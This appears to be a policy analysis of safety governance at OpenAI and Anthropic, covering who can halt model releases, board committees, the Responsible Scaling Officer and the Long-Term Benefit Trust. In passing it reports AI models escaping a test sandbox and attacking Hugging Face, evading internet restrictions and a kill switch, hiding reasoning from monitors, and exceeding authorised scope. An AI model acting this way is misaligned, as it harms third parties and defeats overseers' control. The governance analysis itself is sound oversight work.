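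It is hard to say how much the merger changed. By Stan's count, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, and nothing suggests that Heidecke's post was protected before the reorganisation.

OpenAI also showed restraint after the merger. In August 2026 it slowed work on its next model because the model could carry out cyberattacks, and it later shelved a release. The Next Web credits the company for the August decision but notes that OpenAI has not said who made it. Both decisions came after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Regulators and members of Congress were asking questions, so caution was also in OpenAI's commercial interest. The decisions are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if Jain wanted to hold back a profitable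 model before anything had gone wrong.

Trading some independence for earlier influence on training could make sense if most safety problems are technical and the people involved agree on what to do about them. It is a bad trade in the rarer cases where they disagree, which may be the ones with the most at stake. The new structure may also take time to settle. In August, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were still in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

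### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, left the company in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years, so he had worked there under every head of safety since Superalignment began. In an essay that The Atlantic published on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's culture was more at fault than any missing rule.

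Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, watches for problems and improves its safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A company can tolerate such failures while they are small and reversible, but Robinson thought they would no longer be small and reversible once large groups of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could act without permission. He pointed to the Hugging Face attack, to a model that had got around restrictions on its internet access, and, as Tom's Hardware reports, to a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent.

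He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several independent safeguards keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He urged them to hire people from those industries. He also called for new research, because current tests cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely after release. He did not think regulation alone would be enough, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

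If Robinson is right, moving the safety lead to a different superior would solve only part of the problem. A lead who answered to the board would still have to work at the pace of a company that goes from one launch to the next. But formal power can also affect culture, and a company whose safety lead had delayed several launches and kept the job would probably have a different culture after a few years. Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the speed of the work had made this next to impossible. He is only one former employee and never headed safety, but his word is not the only evidence for the failures he describes, since OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face attack.

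OpenAI replied directly but briefly, saying that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Six weeks later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described those practices at greater length. The company wrote that it had paused some internal training and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. It conceded that the Hugging Face attack had shown the danger of relying only on sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which it tests models. It described several layers of protection, so that if one fails another may limit the harm, which is close to what Robinson had asked for. It also said that the new requirements were slowing its releases. Whether the company keeps them during the next close race with a competitor depends on its culture, which cannot be judged from the document.

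### What is unclear about the post

OpenAI appears to have said little about its head of safety's terms of employment beyond the reporting line through Glaese to Chen. It is unclear who makes the final decision on Jain's rating and pay, or whether any of her bonus or equity depends on launches. If the post is still open, it is also unclear who will choose a permanent head and whether the board will have a say.

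It is also unclear whether Jain can hire, promote and dismiss her research leaders herself or needs Glaese's agreement. OpenAI does not seem to have replaced its promise of computing power to Superalignment with a similar one, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing power Jain's teams have or who decides when they get it. No protection against dismissal is publicly known either.

Even less is known about Jain's predecessors. No record has turned up of who appointed Weng, Madry, Candela or Heidecke, or of whom Weng and Heidecke answered to. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the July 2026 reorganisation made the head of safety less independent or only revealed how dependent the post already was.

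## Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the final decision on whether to release a model to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or anyone he designates. A group of senior staff advises him, and the board can reverse his decisions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, does not make the final decision. Altman could designate one of her superiors, Mark Chen or Mia Glaese, but OpenAI does not seem to have said whether he has designated anyone.

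### From the first test to the decision

The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

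Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. Staff first run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to learn the most an attacker could get out of the model. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

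If the model has reached the High threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists how the harm could happen, the safeguard against each possibility, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or, if it finds the safeguards inadequate, recommend better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

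Altman or his designee can accept or reject the group's recommendation. Either can also decide without waiting for it, because OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The group therefore has no power to stop a release, even temporarily. An executive who overruled the group would have to expect colleagues to find out, because OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but does not promise to publish the group's recommendation.

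Altman, whom the group advises, appoints its members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If a member gives unwelcome advice, he can decline to reappoint them when their one-year term ends instead of dismissing them. He is also responsible for resourcing the work the framework requires, so he controls the budget for the safeguards the group recommends.

Jain's part is less clear. The group oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader", who could now be either Jain or Glaese and has no vote or veto in that role. Jain may belong to the group, but OpenAI does not seem to have published its membership. Her influence probably comes mostly from the tests, because the group and Altman both depend on what her staff find. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Altman has the formal authority and can release a model without her approval, but she has some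 real authority whenever he relies on those findings.

OpenAI may also lower the requirements she applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are demanding, but a safety lead who wanted to hold a release during a race would still have to argue about the competitor's safeguards as well as OpenAI's.

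### What the rewriting changed

In August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). No new version seems to have appeared by early December, and OpenAI has announced no change to who recommends a release, who decides on it or who can reverse the decision.

OpenAI did change how it stops work before a release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's most capable models during training and testing. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". As far as is known, OpenAI's safety staff have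 no stronger power to stop anything, and this one favours caution because uncertainty leads to a pause. But it applies to training and testing, not releases, and OpenAI does not explain who may restart the work or whether a research manager can overrule the pause.

The events before the attack show why OpenAI needed such a rule. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that follows OpenAI's restructuring, compiled a timeline from the company's disclosures and press reports. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. None of this depended on anyone proposing a release, so a power to stop releases would not have prevented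 it.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. The company said it was moving safety and alignment experiments to its new, more secure systems before other research. Both suggest that safety work was receiving computing power in August, but neither gives Jain control of a lasting budget.

In November OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the framework, the group reviews every covered release. The new wording might mean that some releases no longer go to the group, but it seems more likely to refer to the many smaller decisions during training that the group never reviewed, since the same passage covers every stage of a model's development.

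OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document dating from May 2026, is meant to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. It refers readers to the decision steps in the older framework for details of how OpenAI governs releases. It gives the head of safety systems one written right, shared with several other executives and the advisory group, to propose changes to the document through a process run by OpenAI's lawyers. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a weaker version of the old one, partly because it does not itself make the advisory group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient.

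### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, who was therefore helping to review safety at the company he ran. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions.

Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI listed three other members: D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. The company's leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee could delay a release.

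The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 commitments from it. California's are in a memorandum of understanding. The table gives the provisions most important to the committee, based on Not For Private Gain's account of the memorandum and of how far OpenAI had complied by early September 2026.

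| Under the memorandum | Position by early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security | OpenAI had not published the contract |
| The committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a release | Kolter had testified to two formal delays |
| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe meetings of the company's board | Kolter still held the post |
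| By late October 2026, a second director must sit only on the nonprofit's board | OpenAI had not yet named one |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The rule was in the company's charter, but the campaigners doubted that OpenAI followed it |
| The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | There was no public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |

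The memorandum's terms are stronger than those in the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring and has the committee review decisions and the board reverse them if it chooses. The memorandum allows the committee itself to halt a release, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit rather than the company.

The strength of the committee's power to stop a release depends on the unpublished contract. If OpenAI needs the committee's consent before each release, it must wait while the directors read the test results. If the committee only has a right to object, OpenAI can go ahead unless the directors act in time, which a few part-time directors might not do. OpenAI also has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the right covers.

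### Kolter's testimony and the overlapping boards

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes a transcript in which he described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

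Kolter's trial testimony shows that the committee has done more than receive briefings. It is unclear how much the delays affected OpenAI, because the available account does not identify the models or how long they were delayed. The lack of resistance might mean that Altman accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays too minor to be worth fighting, such as a few days.

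The campaigners' main objection is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. When they wrote, all ten of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter were also directors of the company. As committee members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman therefore oversee a business they help to direct. D'Angelo has a further conflict because his company, Quora, runs the chatbot service Poe, a major OpenAI customer. He might have to vote on delaying a model that Quora wants to offer.

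The overlap has some advantages. Directors who attend the company's board meetings hear about its plans earlier than outsiders would, and Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that a chief executive will be more open with a board he does not expect to interfere. The memorandum also binds both boards to the same mission on safety questions, so in principle a director has no divided duty. But it is hard for directors to ignore revenue targets in the afternoon after discussing them all morning, and OpenAI plans to list its shares. The two delays suggest that the overlap has not made the committee useless, but they do not show how it would vote if a lot of money were at stake.

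The lack of staff may be the more serious weakness, because directors cannot object to a problem they have not heard about. At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack, but the committee will have to rely heavily on information from the company under investigation.

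Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, should help the committee understand what it receives. He worked at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that aims to keep AI in line with human interests, and later advised the US government on AI. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the committee, and be a non-voting observer on the company's board, but Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as a director of both boards. If the Foundation's announcement is right, he appears to be the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, as the memorandum required.

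In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI was evidently willing to accept a board member who criticized it. If nobody else has joined or left since September 2024, the committee now has five members, and the three who are directors of the company can outvote the two who are not, Kolter and Christiano.

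### The committee and the head of safety

The committee's known powers cover models and safety practices but not the people who run the tests. OpenAI has published nothing that gives the committee a say in who becomes head of safety, how that person's superiors rate and pay them, or whether those superiors can dismiss them. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the directors can replace Altman, but Chen and Glaese are between Altman and Jain in the reporting line. Removing directors over one unfair performance rating would be grossly disproportionate, so in practice the nonprofit's control of the company does little to protect Jain.

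The memorandum also provides for a compensation committee of independent directors on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that this committee exists. Such committees usually focus on the pay of the most senior executives, and Jain is at least three levels below the board.

No published rule either gives Jain the right to meet the safety committee without her superiors or forbids it. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee, and the committee can demand reports from the leadership. Kolter could presumably ask to see Jain alone, and he may already do so. A private meeting every quarter, whether or not there is bad news, would be better than an occasional one. If Jain had to ask for a special meeting, Glaese and Chen would know that something was wrong and could guess who had complained.

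OpenAI's policy lets any employee report a suspected breach of the framework. This would help Jain if someone had skipped a required test. It would help much less if everyone had followed the procedure and she thought Altman was accepting too much risk, because the framework allows him to do that.

### The two Astra decisions

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model it considered dangerous enough to need new safeguards, and held back Astra's successor. The company had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it delayed parts of the work. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

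The test results gave OpenAI reasons to release Astra. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and accepted that this would obstruct some legitimate security work.

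Other results could have supported a longer delay. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI thought Astra's better behaviour mattered more. A cautious safety lead might have replied that a developer should be less confident about a model's behaviour when the model is better at hiding its reasoning.

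Neither statement identifies the person or body that cleared Astra. OpenAI wrote only that it believed the safeguards were sufficient. If the company followed its framework, the advisory group made a recommendation and Altman or his designee decided. It is unclear what Jain advised, or whether the committee approved the release, received a briefing or asked for changes.

OpenAI also released Astra before updating its framework, though it had described its new safeguards in blog posts. In the framework it had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising the safeguards "at the moment of need". In OpenAI's defence, it had paused some of its most important training for two weeks and kept its largest planned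 run on hold until 28 August, and it learned things from the Hugging Face attack that it could hardly have written down a year earlier. But without a standard fixed in advance, a safety lead who disagreed would have had only her own judgement to set against her superiors'.

OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Again, the company did not say who made the decision.

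The advisory group may have recommended against the release and persuaded Altman, which would mean its advice can affect a decision even when a launch is only weeks away. Glaese or Chen might instead have withdrawn the model before it reached the group, in which case combining safety with research would have worked much as Chen promised. Alternatively, Kolter's committee may have intervened, or Altman may have acted mainly because regulators and the press were watching. Jain's influence would be quite different in each case.

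The decisions suggest that test results mattered. OpenAI released the model that had stayed within its limits in the tests and held back the one that had not, even though it had already planned to release it. That is encouraging, whoever made the decisions. But there is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI disagreed with either decision, so neither shows what happens when a safety lead wants to stop a release and Altman does not. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report on its mission every year. Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose in the first report when and how the committee had delayed or halted a model.

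## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's framework allows Altman to release a model against the advice of his safety staff unless directors intervene. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make "the ultimate determination" about whether the company has properly assessed its models' risks and what to do with the models next. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company, can choose most of the directors to whom Amodei answers.

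### The officer's duties

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, gives the officer six duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and checks that major contracts, such as partnerships to distribute Claude, are consistent with the policy. The officer also oversees how the company carries it out, receives reports of possible breaches, and interprets unclear passages.

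Much of this work leads up to the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If a new model is much better at biology, for example, Anthropic's specialists test it and draft a report on what it can do, which safeguards are in place, how much danger remains and whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues look for weak points in the draft. The report and their criticism then go to Amodei and the officer for approval, after which they promptly inform the board and the trust.

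If a release falls between two reports, the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions would apply, but Anthropic does not define "relevant."

The policy also does not explain what happens if Amodei and the officer disagree. Since both have to approve a report, either can presumably block it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the rules this way and counts both of them among the policy's "veto points". If so, the officer has much more formal authority than Saachi Jain has at OpenAI.

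In the policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain the position" and describes the officer as a designated member of staff, but it has no published rule on who designates, rates, pays or can remove the officer. Amodei could not abolish the post by himself, because the board has to approve changes to the policy, but he could probably give it to someone else and ask the new officer to approve what the old one had refused.

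The officer's control over money is also uncertain. Overseeing the policy includes overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", which could mean that the officer can order more staff and chips for safety work, or can only complain when there are too few.

### How the post changed

The officer's role was smaller in the first version of the policy. Anthropic (2023) made the officer responsible for seeing that staff carried out the company's commitments, and required a quarterly report to the board and the trust that openly noted any failings. The officer had no stated part in approving models. If a model was found to have passed a danger level during training, the chief executive, the head of information security and others were to meet at once to decide whether to delete it, but the policy did not name the officer among them.

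The second version of the policy, in October 2024, gave the officer an equal share in the decision. Anthropic seems not to have changed those governance rules until February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced the whole policy.

| Subject | 2023 | October 2024 to February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving training and releases | No stated role for the officer | Officer and chief executive | Officer and chief executive; sometimes the board and the trust as well |
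| Limiting training without the chief executive | No such power | Officer may do so when a model is just below a danger threshold | No such power |
| Informing the board and the trust | Test results promptly | Decisions before the company goes ahead | Decisions promptly after approval |
| Receiving reports of breaches | Procedure still to be written | Officer | Officer or another executive |
| When safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Temporary measures of equal strength, or else restrictions, including a pause in training | Delay required only in certain competitive situations |

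The officer had a narrow power to limit training and could use it alone. Anthropic normally had to repeat full testing only once a model reached four times its previous effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. If a model had only just stayed below a threshold, the officer could set a lower limit, such as two times, until stronger safeguards were ready. The 2026 version of the policy has no equivalent power.

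Under the earlier rules, directors and trustees heard of a decision before the company acted on it, so an officer who had yielded to pressure could hope that one of them would object in time. Now they may hear of a decision only once Amodei and the officer have made it. An officer can still warn the directors and trustees earlier, but only on their own initiative, and Amodei would probably notice.

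Anthropic strengthened other checks. The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report when Amodei and the officer justify going ahead largely by arguing that Anthropic adds little to the danger competitors already create. For example, Anthropic might concede that a model could help someone make a biological weapon but argue that a rival's model already could. The policy does not assign anyone to judge whether this argument plays a "major role" in the justification. Amodei and the officer presumably judge this first, so they help decide whether they need approval.

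The officer also gained a way to bring in outsiders. Anthropic must commission an external review if a report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that important information is missing, so the officer could trigger a review without Amodei's agreement once such a model existed. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic does not have to wait for them. METR, an independent evaluator, has already questioned the method of one report, while agreeing that the risk was low.

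At least 200 employees receive each report without redactions. An officer who approved a weak one would therefore have many informed witnesses.

### Reports of breaches

The officer no longer has sole charge of complaints, which is probably an improvement. Under the 2024 rules, employees who thought the company was breaking its policy could write anonymously to the officer, and complaints about the officer could go to a director. This was awkward if the officer also ran research, because an employee on a research team might have to report a breach by their superiors to one of those superiors.

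Employees can now take complaints to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. The board gets a quarterly update on both proven and unproven complaints. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any proven breach that involves a material safety risk. In 2024, that was the officer's duty. In March, Anthropic (2026) published a separate policy that lets staff ask informally whether something counts as a breach, without accusing anyone.

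As at OpenAI, these channels cover breaches of the policy, not disagreements about how much risk to accept.

### The dropped commitment to pause

The first policy defined AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models advanced faster than the safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause. The second version kept a form of that commitment, but it allowed temporary safeguards of equal strength and, in a footnote, reserved the right to lower the requirements if a competitor was already creating a serious danger.

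Version 3.0 replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay such a model if all its competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but no delay. Version 3.1 made clear that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit.

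Jared Kaplan, who appears to have been the officer at the time, publicly defended the change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him telling Time magazine that the company had not felt that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The headline slightly overstates the change, since two conditional commitments to delay remain. Anthropic argues in the policy that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research.

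Critics think Anthropic broke its word. According to thezvi, people relied on the earlier promises in making important decisions, and breaking them will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, replies that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. The text of the 2023 policy supports both sides. It included the exception in a footnote, but the main commitment was in bold type on the second page, and few readers would have expected the exception to become the general policy.

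This change probably affects the officer more than any edit to the list of duties. In 2025, an officer who found the safeguards inadequate could cite a published rule, and Amodei could have gone ahead only by breaking it or getting the board to change it. Now the officer has to persuade Amodei that the danger outweighs the benefits, including any benefit from keeping up with competitors. The officer still has the right to withhold approval, but it is harder to use without a fixed standard to cite.

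A pause would also cost more than it would have in 2023. Anthropic no longer promises to plan its finances around one, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a critic who puts the company's deals for computing power at $500 billion. Anthropic would presumably have to keep paying for the chips while they sat idle.

### A co-founder as officer

Both known holders of the post are co-founders of Anthropic who were also in charge of building its models. Sam McCandlish held it while he was chief technology officer. Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over when the second version of the policy appeared in October 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. In spring 2026 thezvi still listed the chief science officer among those whose approval the policy required, which suggests that Kaplan still held the post then. No announcement of a successor has turned up, but he may have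 left the post by the end of the year.

Kaplan is a theoretical physicist. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that, besides serving as Responsible Scaling Officer, he guides Anthropic's long-term research and helps oversee the development of its models. If safety is not his main duty, he is not strictly a safety lead. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, might fit that title better. But Leike has no known power to approve or refuse a release, so the person with the strongest formal authority over safety at Anthropic may spend most of his time on other work.

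Amodei would find it hard to dismiss Kaplan. The seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and the departure of one of them over a safety dispute would alarm staff and investors. Kaplan also has voting power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing gives 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters to a company called Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote. If "continuing" means still employed, Kaplan would lose his vote if he left Anthropic, but he would presumably keep it if Amodei only gave the officer's post to someone else.

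He also oversees model development, so he can learn that a training run has gone wrong without waiting for a report, and he has known Amodei long enough to raise it the same day. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, such an officer should have real authority, because he is well informed and the chief executive trusts him.

Kaplan has to judge work for which he is partly responsible, because in the three lines model his duties span the first line and the second. If a test suggests that a model is too dangerous to train further, he must, as Responsible Scaling Officer, stop a project that he wants to finish as chief science officer. He and Amodei are also close friends who share a view of the world, so they may make the same mistakes. They founded Anthropic on the belief that it was better for them to build powerful AI than to leave it to others, and an officer who doubted this would probably never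 have been offered the post.

Kaplan also held about 242 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, including some options, so every dollar off the share price costs him about $242 million on paper. He would presumably keep most of his shares if he lost the officer's post, so if he held a release, he would have more to lose from a fall in the share price than from dismissal, which was the main fear of the junior safety lead in the earlier worked example.

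It is hard to know how much that affects him. Another $242 million may mean little to someone who is already extremely rich, and a disaster would destroy much of his wealth. Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to a summary attached to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That would weaken the selfish motive, but someone who expects to do a lot of good with the money may be even keener for the share price to rise.

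Most of Kaplan's strengths as an officer would not pass to a successor. An outsider with ordinary stock options and no founder's vote would work under the same written rules, but Amodei could replace that person much more easily.

### What the officer is known to have stopped

There is no public case in which the officer refused to approve a model or delayed one against Amodei's wishes. When Amodei replied to critics in October 2026, he listed the delay of a model called Mythos among the costly things Anthropic had done for safety. Thezvi's account of the reply does not identify who proposed the delay, and Amodei may have wanted it as much as Kaplan did.

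A 2024 review covering McCandlish's time as officer found four small failures to follow the policy. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It had also replaced one set of test tasks without updating the policy, and had not designed its tests in one field to establish the required safety margin. The company published all four failures and judged that none had created much risk. In three of the cases, its remedy included rewording the policy. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushing had made the tests worse. But an officer who can propose changes to a rule may find that easier than insisting that everyone follow it.

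In February 2026, Anthropic made a more important judgement: that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The policy required a written case that any model with this capability would not act on harmful goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule the capability out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Under the rules then in force, Amodei and the officer were responsible for the decision, and they had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless they could show that it had not.

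They concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models this capable. Doing so met much of what the stricter finding would have required. This was a cautious way to handle an uncertain result, but it also shows how much can depend on the officer's reading of ambiguous evidence.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

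Anthropic set up the trust to give people with no financial stake in the company power over its board. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, under arrangements meant to keep them financially independent of the company. Under the original design, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so whether a trustee stays on depends on the other trustees rather than on Amodei.

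The trust owns Class T shares, which earn no money but let the trustees elect and remove directors, at first only a few and later a majority of the board. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had joined. Anthropic has since added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees.

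Shah, Cuéllar and Bernanke know a good deal about running and overseeing institutions, but none is known for technical work on AI safety, so they would find it hard to judge by themselves whether a Risk Report is sound. Anthropic partly solved this in April 2026 by giving the trust regular briefings, the right to request an external review, and a veto over who carries it out. Neither reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

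### From the trustees to the officer

The trustees have more power over what the officer signs than over who the officer is.

| Power | Who holds it | Influence of the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing, rating, paying and removing the officer | Presumably the chief executive | Indirect, through the directors |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | Indirect, since the trust can replace most directors |
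| Approving a Risk Report | The chief executive and the officer | Direct only if the case rests largely on a comparison with competitors |
| Choosing external reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Direct, since the trust must approve the choice |
| Changing the officer's written duties | The board | Consultation only |
| Setting the budget for safety work | Unclear | No direct influence |

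NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms from the prospectus that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. If he replaced an officer who had refused to approve a model, the trustees would have to learn of it before they could act, perhaps at a briefing that his own staff had prepared. They could then press the directors to restore the officer or hold the release. If the directors did nothing, the trust could replace some of them with others who could overrule or dismiss him. That might take weeks, and the model could be on sale by then.

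The slow route can still influence a chief executive before anyone uses it. A chief executive who knows that the trust chose most of the directors will hesitate to do something the trustees would consider outrageous. He has less reason to worry about giving the officer a mediocre rating or a small bonus, because the trustees would probably never hear of it.

The directors could oversee the officer. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. It is unclear whether the committee can halt a release, as OpenAI's can, or whether it meets the officer without Amodei. Narasimhan does come from an industry in which companies routinely abandon expensive products after bad test results.

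Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs the board and sits on its committee for nominations and corporate governance. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors for that work, but they exempt companies controlled by a single holder. Anthropic is exempt because of the trust's power over the board. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of management, but it has therefore allowed a senior manager to help choose the board's members. If Kaplan and Amodei took a serious dispute to the board, the chair would be Amodei's sister, who co-founded the company with both men.

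### The dispute over the trust's power

Critics have doubted the trust's strength for years, partly because shareholders may be able to change it. Anthropic's original design let a large enough majority of shareholders alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and critics complained that the company had not published the size of the majority required. Anthropic had disclosed that the provision existed and defended it as a failsafe, since nobody had tried such a trust before and it might go wrong. The required majority was meant to rise as the trust gained board seats.

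The objection has merit, because a power that others can remove is less useful in a crisis, when investors would have the strongest reason to remove it. Large investors in a private company seldom agree on anything so drastic, and an attempt would be very public, which offers some protection.

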